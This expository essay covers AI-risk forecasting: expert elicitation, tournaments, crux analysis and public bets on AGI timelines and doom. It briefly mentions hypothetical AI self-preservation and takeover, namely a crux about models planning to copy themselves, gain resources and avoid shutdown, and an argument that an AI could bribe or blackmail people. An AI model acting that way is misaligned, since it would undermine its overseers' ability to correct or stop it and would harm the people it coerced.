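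IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts research a question and answer it privately, see one another's anonymous answers, discuss them, and then answer privately again. The organizers average the second set of answers, so nobody has to agree with a confident colleague. But an average can hide a split between two opposed camps, which a SHELF facilitator would have to confront.

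For a quantity such as a date, an expert using IDEA gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The confidence question relies on the finding that people are better at judging intervals than at making them. Analysts then rescale everyone's interval to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert gives 2032 to 2060 with a best guess of 2040, and is 60% confident. To get an 80% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 80/60, which gives roughly 2029 to 2067.

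The rescaling is only a rule of thumb, and it can produce dates in the past when the event may be close. If an expert in late 2026 gives a range of 2027 to 2035, with a best guess of 2029 and 50% confidence, the rescaled 80% interval starts in 2025. That year has already passed, so the analyst has to ask the expert for a new early date.

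## Finding where two forecasters disagree

Nadia puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050 at 21.6%, and Victor puts it at 0.3%. If both have done an interview like Mira's, each has a written definition of the event, a curve for the arrival of AGI and a curve for the catastrophe. They can compare these to find out which of their beliefs differ.

### One factor at a time

They should compare definitions before they compare curves. Nadia is forecasting a permanent loss of human control, while Victor is forecasting extinction. He thinks a loss of control by 2050 would have a one in three chance of killing everybody by then, and he sees no other way for AI to cause extinction. His probability for Nadia's event is therefore 0.9%. This shrinks the gap between their forecasts from 72-fold to 24-fold, although neither has changed their mind.

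They can then split what is left into arrival, risk and delay.

| | Nadia | Victor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by the end of 2050 | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| It ever leads to a loss of control, if it arrives by then | 30% | 2% | 15 |
| Share of those losses that happen by the end of 2050 | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Loss of control by the end of 2050 | 21.6% | 0.9% | 24 |

The three ratios multiply to 24, and most of that comes from the risk given arrival, so Nadia and Victor would resolve little of their disagreement by debating when AGI will arrive. If Victor adopted only Nadia's arrival forecast, his figure would rise to 1.2%. Adopting only her view of the delay would raise it to 1.1%, while adopting only her view of the risk would raise it to 13.5%.

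Ratios work better here than percentage points. Adopting Nadia's arrival forecast raises Victor's figure by 0.3 points and adopting Victor's lowers Nadia's by 5.4 points, but each figure changes by a factor of 1.33.

The shapes of the curves also help identify where two forecasters disagree. The table applies when they differ in only one respect and the risk is the same whenever AGI arrives.

| They disagree about | Arrival curves | Catastrophe curves |
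|---|---|---|
| the event | identical | far apart until both forecast the same event |
| the arrival date | one rises earlier | one rises earlier, but both level off at the same height |
| the risk given arrival | identical | one is the same multiple of the other at every date |
| the delay | identical | one lags, but both level off at the same height |
| the tails | cross at the shared median | cross at the same date, if there is no delay |

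Disagreements about arrival and about delay can look the same on the catastrophe curves, so the two forecasters need the arrival curves to tell which kind of disagreement they have.

People who compare only medians will miss disagreements about the tails. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2040 for AGI, but the first has an 80% interval of 2035 to 2050 and the second has an 80% interval of 2029 to 2090. The second gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, while the first might give it 1%. If both think AGI would have a 20% chance of causing an immediate catastrophe, the second puts the chance of catastrophe by 2029 at 2% and the first puts it at 0.2%.

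### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger comparison from June to October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Over four stages, participants refined their own forecasts and discussed them in teams, and the teams wrote up the main arguments on each side.

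Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament's organizers tried to get around this by paying mostly for other things, such as persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts of smaller events. For questions about years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what the other participants will say and earn more for guessing well. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) argued that such measures could supplement ordinary accuracy scores when outcomes are decades away.

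Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives each group's median. "Catastrophe" means a global catastrophe caused by AI, and "extinction" includes the human population falling below 5,000.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
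| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050 and eight times by 2100. If the groups had disagreed only about the risk once advanced AI arrives, the ratio would have stayed the same. The shrinking ratio suggests that they also disagreed about when it will arrive, although medians as small as one in a million are hard to take literally.

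A survey after the tournament asked for the probability of extinction assuming that AGI arrives by 2070.

| Extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The gap between the two groups narrows a little when they assume AGI, and much more when the horizon is extended by a century. Superforecasters place two-thirds of the risk by 2200 in the century after 2100, while experts place only a seventh there, so a large part of the dispute seems to be about how soon extinction would come. But the questions that assumed AGI did not require AI to cause the extinction. Superforecasters in the main tournament already gave extinction from all causes a 1% chance by 2100, so assuming AGI may have raised their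 estimate less than the table implies.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for support for their existing views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Consistent with the second explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

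Forecasters with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. This is weak evidence for the low estimates. Only five experts were in that top fifth, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which is easier in a small community whose members often talk. The scores also measure how well someone predicts other people's estimates, and the whole group could be wrong.

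### Which side forecast better?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

The experts did better on AI, however. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

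| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if we treat each group as a single forecaster and the four outcomes as independent. The outcomes were related, as in Todd's review, so the true ratio is much lower. The questions also tested only how quickly AI would improve, not how dangerous it would be.

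Both experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the price was $7.50.

Across all participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-run risk. Individual forecasters also did no better than two crude rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. So the results give little reason to trust either side's figure for 2100. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance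 and experts 9%.

### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

One explanation for the stalemate was that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough. To test this, the institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31.

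Participants debated on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. They forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
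| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public reacted to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because of their opponents' arguments. Another went from 65% to 55% after deciding that AI might take over without killing everybody, an outcome that would not count under the definition.

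Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group described them itself. Concerned participants knew that sceptics doubted long chains of theory and thought killing everyone would be very hard. Sceptics knew that concerned participants saw alignment as an unsolved problem and expected competition to make companies careless. Repeating an argument is only a modest test of understanding, though, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

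The definition explains only part of the gap. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%, a 32-fold difference, compared with 167-fold for existential catastrophe.

### Putting a value on a question

The main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change one or both sides' view of the larger dispute. Participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about events by 2030. Participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four more-detailed questions.

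For each crux, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and their probability of catastrophe if it was. Rosenberg and colleagues could then calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no, because the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to the participant's current probability of catastrophe.

The strongest crux was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The project's typical pair on this question were a sceptic and a concerned participant with the aliases Blake and Yael.

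| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, current belief | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To get a single chance of a yes, Rosenberg and colleagues converted both probabilities to odds, multiplied the odds and took the square root, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

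> 22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The project's best question would therefore narrow the gap of nearly 23 points by about one point. The published figures are slightly higher, at 1.2 points or 5.35%, because they come from a logarithmic measure that multiplies the difference in probabilities by the difference in log odds. The measure gives more weight to changes near zero, such as a move from 0.1% to 0.2%.

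If the answer is yes, Blake and Yael would end up further apart, because it would alarm Yael far more than Blake. The expected narrowing comes from the more likely answer, no, which would reassure Yael somewhat. With either answer, both would move in the same direction by different amounts, rather than toward each other.

A similar calculation measures how much a question matters to one person. It divides the expected improvement in that person's forecast, scored logarithmically, by the expected improvement from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. Suppose a question has a 35% chance of resolving yes, and someone at 20% would move to 28% after a yes and to 15.7% after a no. That question would provide only about 2% of the improvement expected from knowing whether the catastrophe will happen. When Rosenberg and colleagues picked out each participant's best question, the median was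 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

They did not ask how participants would respond to learning several answers at once. Nobody can add up the values of the separate cruxes, because the events are related. For example, an AI that can copy itself is probably also better at writing AI software.

### What makes a good crux

In an ideal case, two people agree that the risk of catastrophe is 40% if AI passes some test by 2030 and 2% if it does not. One gives the AI a 90% chance of passing, and the other gives it 10%. Their overall risk estimates are 36.2% and 5.8%, but they will agree on the risk once they know the test result.

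This crux is useful because it resolves soon, the two forecasters expect different answers, and they agree on what each answer would mean. Few of the project's questions had all three properties.

| Question | Deadline | Chance of yes, concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk, if yes / no | Sceptics' risk, if yes / no | Expected effect on a typical pair's disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
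| Evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 2030 | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% | narrows by 5.4% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2030 | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% | widens by 10.3% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year | 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 19.8% | 0.5% / 0.1% | widens by 5.3% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | 2030 | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% | widens by 1.6% |
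| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 2030 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% | almost none |

Each entry is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person.

Two people who give a question the same probability can't expect the answer to bring them closer, measured in points, because consistent forecasters can't predict the direction of their own revisions. If Blake had shared Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points.

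The participants also rarely agreed about the effect. A growth rate above 15% mattered more to the concerned group than any question resolving by 2030. But of the 22 participants, ten thought it would mean more danger, eight thought less and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. They would also have to wait until 2070 to be sure that such growth had not happened.

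On the question about alignment researchers, only one forecaster in the typical pair trusted the researchers' judgment. Riley, at 30%, would drop to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to nearly 34% if they did not. Claire, at 0.0000001%, would not move either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the expected gap grew from about 30 points to about 33.

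These values all depend on people knowing how they would react, which is doubtful. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about AI causing two escalating disasters, their median estimate of the risk if the answer was yes was 37%, but it was 17% after about an hour on nearly the same question. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but several lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers had started taking notice.

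### Why agreement about 2030 can leave 2100 open

Nadia and Victor could agree about everything that will happen by 2030 and still disagree about 2050. Suppose AI improves so quickly that by 2030 they are both certain AGI will arrive by 2050. If nothing else changes, Nadia's figure rises from 21.6% to 27%, and Victor's from 0.9% to 1.5%. The gap grows from 20.7 to 25.5 points because they mainly disagree about how risky AGI would be, and the fast progress changed only their views on when it will arrive.

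Similarly, superforecasters in the tournament expected AI to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, only five years later than the experts' forecast of 2030. But the two groups' probabilities of extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of eight.

A very low estimate also limits how far a forecaster can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can consistently give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. A sceptic would need to see something very surprising before 2030 to come close to the concerned group's estimates. The concerned group can move a long way on less surprising evidence, but many of them expect the decisive events to come after 2030.

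### Similar totals over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organizers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
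| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues subtract the last row from 100% to get totals of 40% and 30%. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40% rather than 30%, because medians for different periods can come from different people. Either way, the sceptics see a serious danger from AI but expect most of it after 2100.

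The sceptics and the concerned participants largely agree about how capable AI will become this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagree about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never".

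The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few percent of tasks may be the hardest, as they have been for self-driving cars. Robots may lag far behind software, and an AI without them would struggle to control physical resources. People may also decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic put the chance of that outcome in 2100 at 20%, while the concerned group put it at 4%. The concerned group replied that an AI could hire, bribe or blackmail people to act for it, and that human-level AI would quickly speed up its own improvement.

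The groups have similar totals but disagree about extinction. Their median probabilities of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%. No one can test a forecast for 3023, but the long horizon still helps locate the dispute, because it shows that "sceptic" is a poor label for people who give a 30% chance of disaster. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

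### Different standards of evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that part of the disagreement has little to do with AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and elaborate predictions usually fail, while concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they differed over whether it is more extraordinary for AI to kill everyone or for humanity to survive alongside something much smarter.

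A concerned participant with the alias Teshi noticed that the two sides also disagreed about multiplying steps, as Carlsmith and Soares had. Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the conditions for extinction, while concerned participants multiplied those of the conditions for survival.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this is a difference in worldview. One said the concerned group might trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, while their opponents can point to the past. A third argued that if a complicated argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough.

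A study could test the first objection by asking the same people to forecast unrelated subjects, such as climate or economic growth, and checking whether the concerned group still gave more weight to theory. The third objection is weaker than it was in 2023, because superforecasters, whose records came mostly from short-range political and economic questions, have since done worse than experts at forecasting AI progress.

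### The cruxes so far

The clearest answer so far is on mathematics. The crux asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list from 1900, or the Collatz conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). That fits the question's description, but under the rules a panel from the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, decides the formal verdict.

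The sceptics had given this a 20% probability and the concerned group 10%. That is a small point in the sceptics' favour, and it contradicts the idea that people who worry more always expect faster progress. But by the participants' own forecasts, one of the most famous results in mathematics should hardly change anyone's P(doom). If the question resolved yes, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%, slightly lower than if it resolved no.

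Another crux was whether an AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters on a set of 100 questions in 2030. Concerned participants gave this a 33% chance and sceptics 19%. An AI model tied with superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026, which makes a yes much more likely, but the question requires the AI to win.

The question about alignment researchers resolves yes if three of the five named people halve their estimates by 2030. At least one of them, Paul Christiano, seems to be moving in the opposite direction, since he warned in November 2026 of a possible disaster within six months. Three of the other four could still halve theirs, so a yes remains possible.

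Anyone who scores the two groups before 2030 should allow for bias in the early results. A question about whether something will happen "by 2030" can resolve yes at any time but usually can't resolve no until the deadline, so the early results will overrepresent fast progress and dramatic events. The METR question is the most important example, because most of the expected narrowing of the groups' disagreement on it would come from a no, which can't come before the end of 2030.

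## Bets about dates

Two forecasters who disagree on a question can bet on it. Each offer a forecaster accepts or refuses puts a limit on their probability, and the money at stake gives them a reason not to exaggerate.

### From odds to a curve

Someone who stakes x to win y gains y if they are right and loses x if they are wrong. If their probability of being right is p, the bet is worth p × y − (1 − p) × x to them on average. That is zero at the break-even probability:

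> p = x ÷ (x + y)

Staking $20 to win $80 makes sense only for someone who gives the event more than a 20% chance. If someone takes that bet but refuses to stake $40 to win $60, their probability is between 20% and 40%. Whether they would stake $30 to win $70 then shows which half of that range it falls in.

Suppose Priya says AGI is coming "soon" and Dan says "not soon". A friend chooses a judge and a test for AGI, then offers each of them bets on three deadlines. The pot is always $100, so someone who stakes $30 stands to win $70.

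| AGI by the end of | Priya will stake | Priya won't stake | Priya's probability, roughly | Dan will stake | Dan won't stake | Dan's probability, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $30 | $50 | 40% | $5 | $15 | 10% |
| 2040 | $70 | $80 | 75% | $20 | $40 | 30% |
| 2050 | $80 | $90 | 85% | $50 | $60 | 55% |

With twelve quick answers between them, Priya and Dan have each replaced a vague word with a rough curve. If the curves rise in straight lines between these dates, Priya's median is late 2033 and Dan's is the end of 2048.

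Priya and Dan both expect to profit if her share of the total stake is between their two probabilities. For 2030, she could put up $25 against his $75. She expects to gain 40% × $75 − 60% × $25 = $15, and he expects to gain 90% × $25 − 10% × $75 = $15. Lowering her share of the $100 towards $10 would give her more of the expected profit, and raising it towards $40 would give Dan more. A bet on 2040 looks more profitable to both because their curves are furthest apart then, but they would have to wait ten years longer for the money.

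A single accepted bet reveals much less than a series of offers. If Priya agrees to stake $25, Dan learns only that her probability is above 25%. She has a reason to hide that it is 40%, because he might demand a larger stake if he knew. Remmelt and Marcus published both of their probabilities in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25% and Marcus (not the AI critic Gary Marcus) put it at about 4%, so any break-even probability between those figures would have suited them both.

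### Paying the pessimist first

A plain bet on doom doesn't work. If Ruth bets $100 that AI will kill everyone by 2036 and she is right, she can't collect her winnings, so she can only lose money, whatever odds she gets.

The remedy is for the optimist to pay at the start and for the pessimist to pay back a larger sum if the world survives. Let A be the advance and R the repayment after T years, both in today's money. Let r be the yearly rate at which both people discount later money for reasons other than doom, such as impatience. If the pessimist gives doom a probability p, the expected repayment is worth (1 − p) × R ÷ (1 + r)^T today, and the pessimist gains if this is less than A. The optimist, whose probability is q, gains if (1 − q) × R ÷ (1 + r)^T is more than A. Both conditions hold when:

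> A(1 + r)^T ÷ (1 − q) < R < A(1 + r)^T ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose the advance is $100, the term is ten years, and the two people put doom at 40% and 1%. With no discounting, they can agree on any repayment between $101 and $167. At a discount rate of 3%, the range is $136 to $224.

If both people discount at the same rate, some repayment suits them both whenever p is larger than q. But if the pessimist is more impatient, they may strike a deal even when they agree about doom, because one wants to borrow and the other wants to lend. An observer who knows only the payments therefore can't tell whether the pessimist strongly believes in doom or just wants cash now.

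### Caplan and Yudkowsky

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ends the world before January 1, 2030. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around" on the Earth's surface then. Each man's heirs inherit his side of the bet.

Rearranging the pessimist's condition gives the break-even probability of doom:

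> p = 1 − A(1 + r)^T ÷ R

In Yudkowsky's bet, A is $100, R is $200 and T is 13 years. The table compares it with a shorter bet that Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn made in 2024, in which the repayment is also double the advance.

| Real discount rate | Yudkowsky's break-even, 13 years | Colbourn's break-even, 3 years and 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
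| 10% | none: worthwhile even at zero | 29% |

At a 5% discount rate, the 2017 bet is good for anyone who puts the probability of doom by 2030 above about 6%. Doubling money in 13 years requires a return of 5.5% a year, so Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how it differed from any other loan.

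Yudkowsky's motives make the bet even harder to interpret. In 2016 he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars, having bet that the AI system AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and that Donald Trump would not become president. Caplan had won all of his bets. Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to exploit Caplan's winning streak by getting him to bet on the world's survival, and he warned readers not to take the bet as a strong statement of belief.

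If people are still alive in 2030, that will favour Caplan's estimate over Yudkowsky's by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to survival. If Yudkowsky had put doom at 35% and Caplan had put it at almost zero, the ratio would be about 1.5 to 1 (100 to 65). If Yudkowsky had put it at 6%, the ratio would be less than 1.1 to 1.

A reader of Caplan's post described an older bet that avoids the collection problem in another way. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds unaligned superintelligence and the world survives. The $1,000 is owed only if people are alive to pay it, so the pessimist doesn't need to be paid in advance. Without discounting, Yudkowsky would expect to break even if he gave that outcome a 1% chance. He could think it unlikely either because he expects such an AI to destroy the world or because he expects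 nobody to build one, so even this bet leaves his view of the danger unclear.

### Survival bets with shorter terms

Colbourn thought in 2024 that AGI was at most five years away and would have about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. For their bet, Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organization of his choice.

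Discounting matters much less because the bet is short. Even at a discount rate of 5% a year, Colbourn expects to break even only if he thinks there is at least a 40% chance that everyone will die before 2028. He said his median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, which put him close to 50% and made the bet roughly fair by his own estimate. If people are alive when the bet ends, the result will favour Grilo by about 2 to 1.

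Some readers objected that a loan would have served Colbourn better. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, so a debt of €10,000 would grow to about €14,200 over the term. He would have to repay the loan or the bet only if the world survived, so the loan would leave him better off however high his P(doom) was. Colbourn replied that the lender could sell his collateral if its price fell, and that a bank would not lend to him because his income was irregular. He also wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said, and thought money for PauseAI in 2024 would do more good than twice as much in 2028.

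In 2026, Caplan repeated his own bet with a Greg Colburn, apparently the same man. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). The pessimist breaks even if the probability of doom by that date is about 46% at a 2% discount rate, or 40% at 5%. If Caplan wins, he will earn roughly 20% a year above inflation, which he considers a much better deal than his 2017 bet. He adds that pessimists who took their own view seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claims to do this.

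That criticism is fair only against people who expect doom very soon. A 20% chance of doom over twenty years is an average hazard of about 1.1% a year. To someone who believes this, a loan at 10% is about as attractive as a loan at 9% would be to someone with no such fear, so the belief gives them little reason to borrow heavily.

### Bets on milestones

Two people can avoid the collection problem by betting on something that happens before any catastrophe, as Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano did with the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be 16%. They staked their reputations and no money. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, and a commenter on the post reports that Christiano confirmed the bet had resolved as yes.

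That outcome was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's. An observer who had given the two men equal weight on such questions should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If AI had failed, the observer should have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or 1.1 to 1, because both men expected it to fail. Another commenter thought the winner should be favoured by only about 1.05 to 1, since neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano agreed that changing the weights very little would be reasonable.

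Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. This doubles the odds, from 1 to 3 to 2 to 3, so he must have thought a medal about twice as likely if transformative AI comes by 2040 as if it doesn't. Given his 8% probability of a gold medal, a failure should have lowered his 25% to 23.7%. Few bettors commit to an update in advance, and without that commitment the loser can easily decide afterwards that the result was unimportant.

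Yudkowsky and Christiano had more trouble agreeing on a bet than settling it. They looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take a risk comparable to Christiano's, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve before the end of the world. Christiano thought the Olympiad was weak evidence about their deeper disagreements, such as whether AI progress will be smooth.

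In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu responded to a claim of a more than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that at most one of several milestones would be met by the start of 2026. According to the prediction market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the milestones included a score above 80% on every task in the MMLU test and a training run on $1 billion of hardware. By February 2025, traders gave them an 8% chance of winning.

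An even bet that something will happen makes sense only for someone who thinks it more than 50% likely, so a person who put dangerous AI at 30% should have refused an even bet on dangerous AI itself. The offer was fairer than it looks because its milestones were easier to reach than dangerous AI. But for the same reason, if the two men lost, that would mainly show that AI had improved faster than they expected, and would show much less about the danger.

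Several larger bets are still open. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 2024) sets out a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks, which range from following the plot of a new film to writing Pulitzer-calibre books. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet by the philosopher William MacAskill and two others, against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, that US output per head will grow by at least 15% within a year. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has bet Caplan that the world economy will either quadruple or halve (*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*).

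| Who expects the larger change | Event | Their stake | Opponents' stake | Break-even | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | AI can do eight of ten tasks | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% | end of 2027 |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen | US output per head rises 15% in a year | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% | end of 2033 |
| Karnofsky | world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half | $1,000 | $5,000 | 17% | end of 2044 |

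Brundage took a great risk. Even if AI can do seven of the ten tasks, he needs it to do one of the other three, which are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. He must have been very confident to accept the odds, but readers can infer almost nothing from them about Marcus's confidence, because Marcus would expect to profit if he put Brundage's chance anywhere below 91%. Marcus and Brundage both warn readers about this.

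In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. If his own probability was 91%, a win would be evidence for his judgment over theirs by about 5 to 1, and a loss would be evidence for theirs by about 9 to 1. Either result should change an observer's mind far more than the Olympiad did, because the forecasts are much further apart.

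The stakes of the growth bet are not enough for the same calculation, because they show only that one side's probability is above break-even and the other's is below it. If one side gives explosive growth a 40% chance and the other gives it 5%, explosive growth would favour the first side by 8 to 1, and its absence would favour the second by 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1. If they give it 21% and 19%, neither result would favour either side by much. A winner of Karnofsky's bet would also have to say whether a boom or a collapse had happened, since the two support very different views of AI.

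### Where bets mislead

The break-even formula assumes that a dollar is equally useful whoever wins. MacAskill's side may have little need for more money in a world where output per head has jumped by 15% in a year. If winnings would be worth half as much to them in that world, their break-even probability rises from 20% to 33%. The same adjustment applies to Moll and Ho, who would lose money when it mattered less to them, so the bet would benefit them on average at any probability below 33%.

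In other bets, the adjustment goes the opposite way. In May 2025, Grilo staked $2,000 against $1,000 from the superforecaster David Manheim that US unemployment would not rise above 8% within roughly two years. In dollars, Manheim breaks even if the probability of such a rise is 33%, but he pointed out that money would be worth more to him if he won, because the economy would be doing badly. If it were worth 50% more, his break-even probability would be 25%. He based his forecast partly on US economic policy, so a win for him would be weak evidence about AI.

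In an advance-payment bet, the pessimist benefits only by using the money before the catastrophe. Someone who puts Caplan's $100 in a savings account until 2030 gains nothing if the world ends. But the optimist would like the pessimist to keep the money safe. Requiring the pessimist to keep $200 in a locked account would remove the risk of default but leave the pessimist with less to spend than before the bet.

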